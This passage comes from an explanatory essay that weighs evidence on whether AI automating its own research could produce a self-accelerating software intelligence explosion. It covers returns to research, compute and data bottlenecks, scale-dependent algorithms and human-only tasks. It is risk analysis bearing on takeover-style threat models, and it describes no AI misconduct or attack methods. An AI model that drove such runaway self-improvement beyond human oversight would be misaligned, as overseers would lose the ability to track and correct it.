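It is generous in another respect, because a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to reconcile with the duplicated effort that Chan and colleagues themselves list as a source of friction. If λ were 0.6 and r stayed the same, reaching the tenfold pace would take about three years instead of a year and a half. It would also require about twenty doublings of efficiency, a million-fold gain, and r would have to stay above 1 throughout.

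### Why the estimates are weak

The statistical uncertainty alone is large. The 90% intervals for r around the three central estimates run from 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, from 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and from 1.1 to 3.2 for language models. Only the language model interval lies entirely above 1.

Computing power and software also improved together during the years the data cover, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from the researchers. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs, so its full benefit depended on having more chips. If much of past software progress depended on more chips in this way, r would be lower with hardware held fixed.

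Researchers are also hard to count. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each field, but language models also benefit from ideas from elsewhere in AI. If those neighbouring fields grew more slowly than language-model research, the count overstates the growth in effort and the estimate of r is too low, while faster growth would make the estimate too high.

The estimates also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The feedback loop depends on how many AI researchers a company can run, but the data measure how efficiently it can train a model. More efficient training produces more capable researchers rather than more of them, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in capability is worth. Chan and colleagues point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius, in which case gains in capability would be worth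 more than the model assumes.

Economists have also tested these equations mainly on growth of a few percent a year. An AI workforce that grew several-fold in a year would be far outside that range.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, shows how much judgement goes into a single value of r. They start with 1.4 from image recognition and double it to 2.8 because better training also makes AI systems more capable. They raise it to 4 for improvements made after training. They lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy ideas that appear at each new scale of hardware. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to account for easy ideas that would be used up by 2030.

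The doubling in the first step is a compromise. Small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. If Davidson and Houlden had used 1.7 and kept everything else the same, they would have gotten an r of about 1.0, which is on the borderline. Using 2.5 would have given about 1.5.

This supports the critics' claim that the explosion model is unproven, but it gives little reason to be confident that r is below 1.

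### How large and how long

Davidson and Houlden use these estimates to simulate what would happen after full automation, with hardware held fixed. They imagine a company replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much mental work, but they expect software progress to be only about 8 times as fast at first, with a range from 2 to 32. Most of their methods gave a speed-up between 10 and 28 times, and they deliberately chose a lower figure. Much of the extra labour would duplicate other work or be held up by the fixed supply of computing power for experiments.

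After the initial jump, the simulated pace depends on r, which falls as software nears its limits. Davidson and Houlden place those limits between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the first fully automated system. They base this range on guesses about how much more efficiently people learn than such a system would, and how far human learning falls short of the best possible. They call this a massive remaining uncertainty.

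The simulations give about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten. For the same amounts of progress within four months, the chances are about 40% and 10%. A "year of progress" here includes the usual contribution from new hardware, so three years of overall progress would require about six years' worth of ordinary software progress. Anthropic's threshold is two years of progress in one year.

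Davidson and Houlden think AI could not advance by thirty years' worth of progress in one year without a major change in how it works. The intelligence explosion they describe would quickly produce a few years' worth of progress, or perhaps ten, and then peter out. This is much milder than the transition within days or weeks that some earlier writers thought possible, but it would still take AI systems from the level of human experts to well above it.

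These percentages mostly reflect the ranges chosen for the inputs. Davidson and Houlden sampled r evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.4 and 3.6, which alone implies a chance of just under 60% that progress accelerates at all. The chance of three years of progress in one year is similar, but it counts a partly different set of simulations, because a large initial jump can produce that much progress even if r is slightly below 1. Davidson and Houlden say they don't much trust the specific numbers. The more reliable result is that the size of the burst depends on the initial jump and the distance to the limits as well as on r.

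### The shapes an explosion could take

In the standard equation, any r above 1 leads to infinite efficiency at a definite date, as in the 145-day example. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Toby Ord, argues that this result comes from treating feedback as continuous. In practice, an AI system has to finish an improvement before its successor can build on it. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time.

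Suppose that each trip takes a month, and that capability doubles on the first, quadruples on the second and grows sixteenfold on the third. This growth is faster than exponential, because the percentage gain keeps rising. But only twelve trips fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount, so capability never becomes infinite. It could reach infinity by a fixed date only if the time per trip shrank towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many trips to fit in before then. Ord thinks this very unlikely, because each kind of improvement probably takes some minimum time.

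He finds a different course plausible, in which AI progress starts out exponential, at a rate set by human researchers. The growth rate rises only during the changeover from human to machine speed, as AI takes over the work and the loop shortens. Once the loop can't get any shorter, progress continues exponentially at a much faster rate, then levels off as the technology approaches its limits.

This course never reaches infinity, so it does not meet Cunningham and colleagues' strict definition, but it could easily count as a software intelligence explosion. Critics who find the infinite version absurd may well be right, but that objection does not refute the finite version.

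Ord also doubts that measurements could show which course AI is on. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would clearly be accelerating, but it could then keep accelerating, settle at a fast steady pace or plateau. Measuring r above 1 over a limited period would give some evidence for an explosion, but could not confirm one without the assumption that the same equation would keep holding. Anthropic faces this difficulty when it judges whether "even greater acceleration" is likely.

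Ord does not treat acceleration as necessary for danger either. If automation only made research ten times as fast and left the shape of the progress curve unchanged, the world would still get a decade of human-paced progress every year.

### How strong the loop is with partial automation

The model so far assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues offer a condition that also applies while people still do much of it. Progress sustains its own acceleration if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

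return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on AI capability > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The return to research is how much software efficiency eventually gains from extra research effort. The middle term is how much more research a company gets done when its AI becomes more capable. The last term is how much more capable AI becomes when the software is more efficient.

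This is a more general version of the test for r. Under full automation, research effort rises in proportion to efficiency, so the last two terms multiply to 1, leaving only the return to research. With partial automation, better software adds less to research effort, so the loop is weaker.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have the number of staff and the supply of chips, so the return is about 1.

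They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. Their figure for the last term is 6.5, which means an efficiency gain of about 15% raises a model's score by one point.

They have almost no direct evidence for the middle term, so they work out how large it would have to be. With the other two terms at 1 and 6.5, it must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to increase research effort by more than about 15%. If a point raises research effort by 15%, and that effort eventually makes the software 15% more efficient, the gain is just enough to produce another point. If each point adds less effort than that, every round of improvement is smaller than the one before.

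Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much each point has sped up engineers so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. In a company survey, Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, so each point added about 9%. Multiplying 1 by 0.09 by 6.5 gives a loop strength of about 0.6, well below the threshold of 1. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over those 16 points.

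The true figure for the period may well be lower than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain. Even a real fourfold gain on engineers' tasks would raise total research effort by less than fourfold, because research also needs computing power for experiments.

But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they think the value of a point is rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because a model has to be fairly capable before it is useful in research. The average wouldn't show this kind of change. If the first eight points raised research effort by a third and the next eight tripled it, the total gain would still be fourfold, but the earlier points would have added about 4% each and the later ones about 15%, which is around the threshold. Nobody has shown that this happened, but Chan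 and colleagues read the analysis as a sign that gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9% figure. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting all kinds of software progress. Using that estimate in their formula, with nothing else changed, would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% figure. Slower improvement, at 2.5 times a year, would raise the threshold to about 18%. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would mean a lower return to research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

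The calculation is therefore reasonable evidence that, on the most widely used figures, the loop was not yet sustaining itself, but it is weak evidence about how close the loop was to doing so.

### Loops through revenue and hardware

Besides the software loop, Cunningham and colleagues describe financial feedback loops. More capable AI earns a company more revenue, which it spends on more chips and data to make its AI even more capable. They think this is self-evidently already happening, although outside investors still supply most of the money that AI companies spend.

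Some of that money buys computing power for experiments and for running AI researchers, which speeds up software research. Some pays for larger training runs, which improve models even without better algorithms. Revenue also pays for data, and wider use of AI generates more data.

The strengths of these loops add up. If the software loop has a strength of 0.6 and the economic loops contribute 0.5, the total is 1.1 and progress keeps accelerating on its own, although neither would be enough alone. The 0.5 is an illustration, since Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated the strength of the economic loops. They expect the economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

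AI could also improve the chips it runs on. Ord describes an early version of this idea, which Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, proposed in 1985. In this scenario, AI researchers do all the work needed to double the speed of computer chips, and they run on those chips. If the first doubling takes two years, the faster researchers finish the next in one year and the one after that in six months, so the whole series fits into four years. Ord notes, however, that chip progress has needed more and more researchers and capital, and that there is a limit to how quickly anyone can manufacture a new generation of chips. Chan and colleagues likewise expect hardware to respond more slowly than software because factories and data centres take years to build, but they note that AI already helps to design chips and might one day speed up production through better robots.

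These loops matter for premise 2 of the objection, that a software intelligence explosion is the only route from automated research to catastrophe. Software, revenue and chips together might sustain an acceleration even if software progress could not do so with hardware held fixed. A critic could widen the premise to cover any self-sustaining acceleration, but would then have to show that all of these loops together are too weak to produce one. This acceleration would be slower because a company would have to wait for new chips and data centres, which would give outsiders more time to notice what is happening.

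## Whether experiments and compute would stop the loop

Researchers can't tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method will work, so they train models with it and measure the results, which takes computing power. Better planning can save some of that power, but even if a company chooses every experiment well, a fixed stock of chips limits how many ideas it can test each month, however many AI researchers it has. Progress then slows because the remaining ideas are harder to find and take more experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson, calls this the best objection to a software intelligence explosion and then argues against it.

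The scarce resource in this argument is experiment compute, the computing power used to test research ideas. A company also needs computing power to run its AI researchers and to do the final training runs for the models it releases. Some models of the feedback loop leave experiments out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers, so it leaves open whether a shortage of computing power for experiments or training could prevent an explosion.

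### How a fixed stock of compute could cap progress

The objection depends on whether research labour can make up for a lack of experiments. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other. They are complements if a shortage of one limits what more of the other can achieve. Economists often describe both cases with a constant-elasticity production function:

research effort = [½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

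K is experiment compute and L is research labour, each relative to today's amount, so effort starts at 1. The halves give the two inputs equal weight, as Davidson assumes. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how well one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes if ρ is above 0 and complements if it is below 0. Some papers instead use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma) = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

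Suppose AI gives a company a hundred times as much research labour while its experiment compute stays fixed. If the inputs are substitutes and ρ is 0.5, research effort becomes (½ + ½ × 10)², or about 30 times today's. If they are strong complements and ρ is −1, it becomes 1 ÷ (½ + ½ × 0.01), or 1.98 times today's, and even unlimited labour would not raise it above 2 times.

The table gives research effort relative to today's for larger and larger amounts of labour, with experiment compute fixed.

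| Research labour | Substitutes (ρ = 0.5) | Borderline (ρ = 0) | Weak complements (ρ = −0.2) | Strong complements (ρ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.46 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.33 |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 30 | 10 | 6 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 times | 266 | 32 | 10 | 2.00 |
| Unlimited | No limit | No limit | 32 | 2 |

A ceiling on research effort would normally prevent an explosion, whatever the value of r, because effort would stop growing while each improvement was still harder to find than the last. The only exception is if each discovery makes the next one easier, in which case even a human team of constant size would progress faster and faster. Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive this result in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and consider the exception fairly implausible. In the borderline case, there is no ceiling but effort grows only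 as the square root of labour, so an explosion would require r to be above 2 instead of 1, unless the estimate of r already allows for fixed compute, as Forethought's do.

Estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, according to Davidson, which implies ceilings between about 2 and 100 times today's pace. Researchers at Epoch AI had used −0.4, from American manufacturing, and concluded that an explosion would fizzle out before software became ten times as efficient. At −0.4, the ceiling is about six times today's pace. Software progress could still triple, as in Anthropic's example of its threshold, with about 22 times as much research labour. A company could therefore face a fairly severe compute bottleneck and still reach the threshold's doubled pace, at least until the easier ideas ran out.

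### How AI companies have traded labour against compute

Manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on AI companies. The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. For each company and year, they estimated staff numbers, average pay, the rental price of computing power, and the amount of computing power used for research.

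They inferred σ from how the companies responded to prices. Suppose the price of computing power halves relative to wages. If σ is 1, a company doubles its computing power per employee and divides its budget as before. If σ is above 1, it more than doubles its computing power per employee, using chips in place of staff, and if σ is below 1, it increases it by less. The estimate was 2.58, which means the company would use about six times as much computing power per employee. On this measure, computing power and staff are strong substitutes, and the need for computing power to run experiments would not stop an explosion.

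This estimate assumes that a unit of computing power was equally useful for research in 2014 and 2024. But a company that trains larger models may also need larger experiments, because a method that works in a tiny model can fail in a huge one. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run near the size of the largest models it can afford. They calculated this number by dividing research compute by training compute. If both grow tenfold, the number stays the same.

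That change reverses the answer. Computing power became much cheaper per unit, but training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Wages still made up a shrinking share of research costs, which suggests that companies could not replace the experiments with staff. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company also runs more near-frontier experiments.

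Neither side can cite this study with much confidence. Proponents of the explosion model who rely on 2.58 must assume that useful experiments don't have to grow with frontier models, and sceptics who rely on −0.10 must assume that they do. Whitfill and Wu give a reason to distrust each figure. Accounting for the size of training runs changed the estimate, which should not have happened if the version that produced 2.58 were correct. The version that produced −0.10 depends on worse data.

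The worst data problem concerns research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. An error of the same size everywhere would not affect σ, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both estimates. The near-frontier estimate is more vulnerable because a fixed ratio keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant in the data. The study also has only 27 observations. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute another way, the first estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, just low enough for the inputs to count as complements.

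Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, described these findings a year later as inconclusive. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software-driven explosion doesn't appear possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but it is unclear whether experiments do.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could find out more by randomly varying the amounts of labour and experiment compute they give research teams. They note that using AI labour instead of people would make this cheaper. Their cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Judging by the first row of the table, such a survey would be unlikely to settle the matter. Doubling the researchers raises research effort by 33% if the inputs are strong complements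 and by 46% if they are substitutes, and few managers could guess that precisely. The cases differ clearly only after larger increases in labour than any company has yet tried.

### What compute budgets can and cannot show

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for R&D in 2024, and that only about $500 million of that, or 10%, went to the final training runs of models it released. Epoch AI based this split on press reports of OpenAI's total compute costs and its own estimates of what it cost to train the models OpenAI published or released between April 2024 and March 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, other researchers have found similar ratios at Chinese companies and for the open OLMo 3 models.

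This is very different from the ratio Whitfill and Wu used, although both concern OpenAI in the same year. Their ratio was based on a press report that listed $3 billion for training models and $1 billion for "research compute amortization". Epoch AI points out that it is unclear what these categories mean. Some of the money listed as training may well have paid for experiments.

Epoch's estimate shows that final training runs are a small part of the computing power behind a new model. OpenAI is unlikely to have spent billions of dollars on exploratory work it considered optional. But besides experiments, the other 90% includes generating synthetic training data, basic research and other R&D work.

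Even an exact figure for experiments would not show whether compute and labour are complements. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends efficiently, an input's share of the budget equals the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more of that input. The share therefore measures the value of a little more compute today, not what would happen if labour grew a hundredfold and compute stayed the same. Compute and labour start out equally important in every column of the table, but the hundredfold increase in labour multiplies research effort by anything from 2 to 30, depending on the column.

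A large experiment budget may even strengthen the case for an explosion, because better researchers could use all that spending more efficiently. Forecasters who expect very fast progress do not assume that experiments will become unimportant. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company will use 35% of its computing power for research experiments and only 5–10% to run the AI systems that do the research.

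Companies are also increasing their compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If AI labour were abundant and experiments were the bottleneck, research effort would rise in proportion to experiment compute, as long as the necessary experiments did not get larger. So compute bottlenecks are a much stronger objection to a software intelligence explosion than to rapid progress from software and hardware together.

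### Getting more research from the same chips

Davidson thinks ρ is higher in AI research than in manufacturing, most likely between −0.2 and 0. Part of the argument is that the factory estimates typically come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply research labour by many factors of ten. Most of these estimates also cover short periods. Long-run estimates are closer to 0, perhaps because firms eventually find production methods that suit the inputs they have in abundance. Factories might take decades to reorganise in this way, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could do it in days or weeks.

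The factory estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not more able ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one. If they are right, a team as good as today's best researchers would already reach the sixfold limit implied by the manufacturing figure. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but it would be surprising if unlimited superhuman labour could do no better than that team.

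Davidson considers any ceiling below ten implausible, because abundant AI researchers could save compute in so many ways. They could test ideas on smaller models, design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, and optimise every part of the code. A sceptic who accepts a low ceiling has to explain why it lies so close to the present pace. A company with OpenAI's chips would surely make much slower progress if its staff thought a tenth as fast as OpenAI's and its best researcher were only as good as OpenAI's median one. If worse researchers would slow a company that much, it would be a strange coincidence for the gains from better ones to run out just above the level of OpenAI's present staff.

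The sceptic can answer that it isn't a coincidence. The slow company could not keep its chips busy, whereas researchers at real AI companies complain that they have too few chips. Those complaints are a fair sign that experiments are already scarce. But AI companies also pay talented researchers very high salaries, which would make little sense if extra labour were nearly worthless.

History also counts against the simplest version of the compute bottleneck objection. Computing power for AI experiments has grown much faster than the number of researchers since 2012. If compute and labour were strong complements, labour would have become the bottleneck long ago, and companies would be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on chips. Instead, that share has grown. A sceptic can maintain the objection only by measuring compute by the number of near-frontier experiments, which has grown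 far less.

Efficiency gains also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Davidson points out that when software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, as well as twice as many AI researchers. Research effort then doubles even if the two inputs are strong complements, and whether progress accelerates again depends on r. However, efficiency might not improve equally for both inputs, because experiments mostly involve training models, whereas running AI researchers means using models that are already trained. If efficiency improved more slowly for experiments, they could still hold back the loop.

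Near-frontier experiments are a problem for this argument too. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms improve experiments and frontier training runs equally, so the ratio between them doesn't change. If an experiment has to use 1% as much compute as the largest training run, a company that puts its efficiency gains into more capable models can still run only a hundred experiments with the compute of one training run. It could run more experiments and expand its AI workforce by keeping the capability of its models fixed for a while and training them with less and less compute. It could later use that workforce to develop more capable models. This plan works only if what researchers learn from models of the old capability still applies to better ones.

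Davidson also doubts that near-frontier experiments are essential. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so there has been enough compute for fewer experiments of nearly that size. If these experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, but it didn't. However, the number of experiments that one company can run may not have fallen, which weakens this evidence. A company whose spending on a model has grown from $1 million to $100 million can still run 500 experiments at a thousandth of the model's size for half the cost of training it.

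Finally, Davidson argues that a company needs only one good route to better AI, whereas the production function assumes that a shortage of any input limits overall progress. If large experiments are too expensive, AI researchers could work on better data or on the programs around a finished model. Sceptics therefore have to show that compute limits every route. But a route that needs little compute may yield only small gains. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that uses chips at 50% efficiency, where further work can at most double the efficiency. They expect AI to help more with some parts of model training than others, which could produce a spurt of growth that stops when the remaining parts become the bottleneck.

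Davidson concludes that compute bottlenecks would probably not stop an explosion in its early stages, since values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The table suggests that bottlenecks would matter sooner. With a thousand times as much labour, research effort would still be 10 times today's if ρ is −0.2, but that is about a third of the 32-fold increase if ρ is 0.

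### Improvements that need larger training runs

A company with all the compute it wanted for experiments could still have too little for training, because some improvements, such as the transformer, give their full benefit only in large training runs.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They first took a small modern language model and reversed well-known improvements one at a time. Most had made training less than twice as efficient, and all of them together accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

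They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design, in models of up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending these trends to the size of 2023 training runs gave early transformers a 352-fold advantage over the LSTM. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more in large runs, contributed a factor of 3.7, and all the other improvements contributed 2.6. The three factors multiply to about 3,360. The first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the gain, counted in doublings.

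This matters for the loop because scale-dependent improvements can look like a steady stream of discoveries. Suppose a new design is twice as efficient as the old one in today's largest training runs, four times as efficient in runs ten times as large, and eight times as efficient in runs a hundred times as large. If a company makes its runs ten times larger every year, its efficiency relative to the old design doubles annually, although nobody has discovered anything since the first year. If the company stops enlarging its runs, the doubling stops. In a real example from Gundlach and colleagues, one series of transformers improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with a simpler kind of transformer.

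J. Tillman's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Forethought, 2026) helps show how much such gains may inflate estimates of r. Tillman uses an earlier version of the paper, in which training efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025. With training runs held at one small size, the gain would have been only 155-fold, so efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every seven. If progress at fixed compute is about half as fast as measured, an r of 1.4 becomes 0.7. Davidson and Houlden's final estimate already includes a similar adjustment, so halving it would partly count that adjustment twice.

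In Tillman's simple model, each scale of training has its own pool of useful algorithms, and a new pool opens when training runs become large enough. If compute stopped growing, a huge AI workforce could quickly find all the algorithms in the open pools, and would then stall until training compute grew enough to open another.

The same model can also imply that an explosion is more likely, because nobody knows how much the later pools contain. A company whose largest training runs used 10^32 operations might find many algorithms that do not help at 10^27. A fixed amount of compute can also be large. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, whereas Meta used about 31 million hours on more powerful chips for a comparable model. DeepSeek's most valuable innovations work best at scale, yet even its limited hardware was enough to benefit from them.

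Scale-dependent improvements are also hard to discover because they may look modest or even harmful in small models. This is some of the best evidence against relying on small experiments. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, described the opposite problem, in which many innovations "look good at small scale" but not at large scale. Both problems make near-frontier experiments more valuable.

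But Gundlach and colleagues made their own discovery with small experiments, training models of several sizes on eight chips over three days and extrapolating the trends by about five orders of magnitude. If that method is reliable, AI researchers could use it to find scale-dependent improvements with little compute, though they would still need large training runs to benefit from them. Otherwise, the evidence that past progress depended on scale is weak too. Changing the difference between the two designs' trends by 25% in either direction moves the estimated total gain from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860, although most of it still comes from scale-dependent changes. The study also leaves out the reinforcement learning behind much of the progress since 2023.

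A 2026 essay in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter weighed this evidence against an error that would make r too low. Its author thinks software efficiency improves about tenfold a year, not threefold. That would roughly double r, cancelling the effect of halving it for scale dependence. The author also suspects that much of the progress has come from better data, because AI capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If so, AI researchers might be able to keep making progress with the chips they have.

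The author still leans against a software intelligence explosion, thinking compute bottlenecks are probably strong, but gives about a 15% chance that software could become 100,000 times as efficient within a year. Davidson, arguing the opposite side, put the chance of a gain that large without new hardware at between 10% and 40%. The two disagree about how likely compute is to stop the loop, but the 15% estimate falls within Davidson's range. Both estimates are for a far larger gain than the 27-fold one in Anthropic's example.

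## Whether data, unautomated tasks and elapsed time would stop it

A company with enough computing power for its experiments could still run short of training data, depend on people for part of the work, or have to wait months for each new model to train. If a limit lengthens every step of the feedback loop by the same proportion, it delays an explosion without preventing one, because each step still takes less time than the one before. A ceiling on research effort, which a shortage of experiment compute could impose, is more serious because it would rule out an explosion if it were low, though a high ceiling would only limit how far the explosion went.

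### Running out of data

Forecasters usually divide AI progress into growth in computing power and "algorithmic progress", which is whatever computing power doesn't explain. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued that much of this remainder comes from better training data. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a family of models that performs far better than the older Llama 2 despite having almost the same design and training method. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which resemble the tests used to compare models.

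Millidge relied on experience in the field and offered no detailed evidence, but proposed testing the claim by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same amount of computing power. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a small experiment of this kind. The experimenters combined model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Measured in doublings of efficiency, about two thirds of the gain came from data.

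That share may be lower for the largest models. Data quality matters more for small models, which have little capacity, than for large ones, which can absorb plenty of mediocre text. Many improvements in model design are meant to make huge training runs possible, so a small experiment can't show their value. The experiment also left out reinforcement learning, which has produced many of the gains of the past two years.

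Estimates of r count better data as software progress, so it matters how much of the past gains came from data. If two thirds did and those gains stopped, an r of 1.4 would fall to about 0.5, and the loop would no longer sustain itself. This is a worst case, since researchers who now work on data could switch to something else.

Chan and colleagues cite a 2024 projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Better filtering can't make up for this indefinitely, because most of the datasets in the experiment were different selections from the same large collection of web pages. People may also struggle to write useful demonstrations of a task for AI systems that already do it better than they do.

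Companies have responded by having models produce their own data. In mathematics and coding, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a computer checks which ones succeed, and the model learns from the results. How well this works depends on how quickly and cheaply attempts can be checked. An AI system that suggests a change to training code can run the code and measure the effect. If it suggests a new drug, it may have to wait for laboratory results that are slower, noisier and more expensive. AI research is closer to coding than to biology in this respect, so the feedback loop could keep running on synthetic data even if progress in medicine stalled. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has noted that automated researchers could have found many past improvements in training data just by testing different datasets.

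Models can also learn from other models. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of a larger model, BERT, with 3% of the computing power used to train BERT. A copy like this is slightly worse than the original, so a company could use this method to get cheaper AI researchers but would need other methods to get better ones.

Forethought argues in an essay that data shortages would slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Software progress partly consists of getting the same ability from less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment, so the explosion doesn't need an ever-growing supply. Forethought concedes that data quality is a harder problem. Companies now improve their data by drawing on experts' knowledge, for example by paying former investment bankers to build financial models. To surpass the best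 experts, AI would have to create better examples itself.

AI systems might also understand the methods they invent less well than existing ones. Today's models learned about transformers from millions of tutorials, forum posts and programs written by people, but no such material would exist for a method that AI had just invented.

Forethought answers that these handicaps would be about the same at every stage. In the earlier example with r at 1.5, the first three doublings of efficiency took 30, 24 and 19 days. If poorer data made each doubling take 50% longer, they would take 45, 36 and 29 days, so progress would be slower but would still accelerate. But if the delay factor (1.5 in this example) grew by more than about 26% with each doubling, it would cancel the acceleration. Forethought offers only indirect evidence that the handicap is small: data in many fields has already been approaching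 the level of human experts, and progress in those fields has plausibly not slowed.

Forethought thinks a lack of data could also delay the initial automation of AI research. Models have plenty of code to learn from but far fewer examples of good research judgement, so companies might have to record researchers' screens or build training exercises for most parts of the job. Similarly, Millidge came to expect slower progress because models that need so much expert-made data seem to lack the general ability to learn. A lack of data is therefore more likely to delay full automation than to stop the loop afterwards, unless good data becomes steadily harder to make.

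### Work that AI cannot do

Suppose that 10% of research time goes on work that only people can do, and that AI does everything else instantly. A project that used to take 100 days now takes ten. Research is ten times as fast, and making AI even better at its own share of the work cannot speed it up further. If people still do a share h of the original work and AI does the rest s times as fast as they did, then:

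speed-up = 1 ÷ [h + (1 − h) ÷ s]

| Share of work still human | Speed-up if AI does the rest 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI does the rest instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 33% | 2.5 | 3 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 100 |

A company can meet a twofold threshold while people still do a lot of the work. In Anthropic's example, software progress has to triple for the overall pace to double. If software progress speeds up as much as research does, people could still be doing about a quarter of the original work when AI does the rest ten times as fast, or a third when AI does it instantly.

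*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* bases its model of the loop on a similar division. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can perform, and efficiency is how much research it produces on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Greater efficiency moves a company from the middle column of the table towards the right-hand one, but moving it down to the next row requires greater capability. Extra copies of an AI system don't necessarily help with the tasks AI can't yet perform.

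A human share that stayed at 10% would prevent self-sustaining acceleration, because research effort could not grow past the tenfold limit without more people. If r were 1.5, each doubling of efficiency would then take about 1.6 times as long as the last.

But the human share may keep shrinking, and the ceiling doubles each time the share halves. In the same example, the share would have to fall from 10% to 6.3% by the next doubling of efficiency, and to 4% by the one after that, just to keep progress steady. It would have to fall faster for progress to accelerate. An explosion therefore requires AI to take over the remaining tasks quickly enough, though not all at once.

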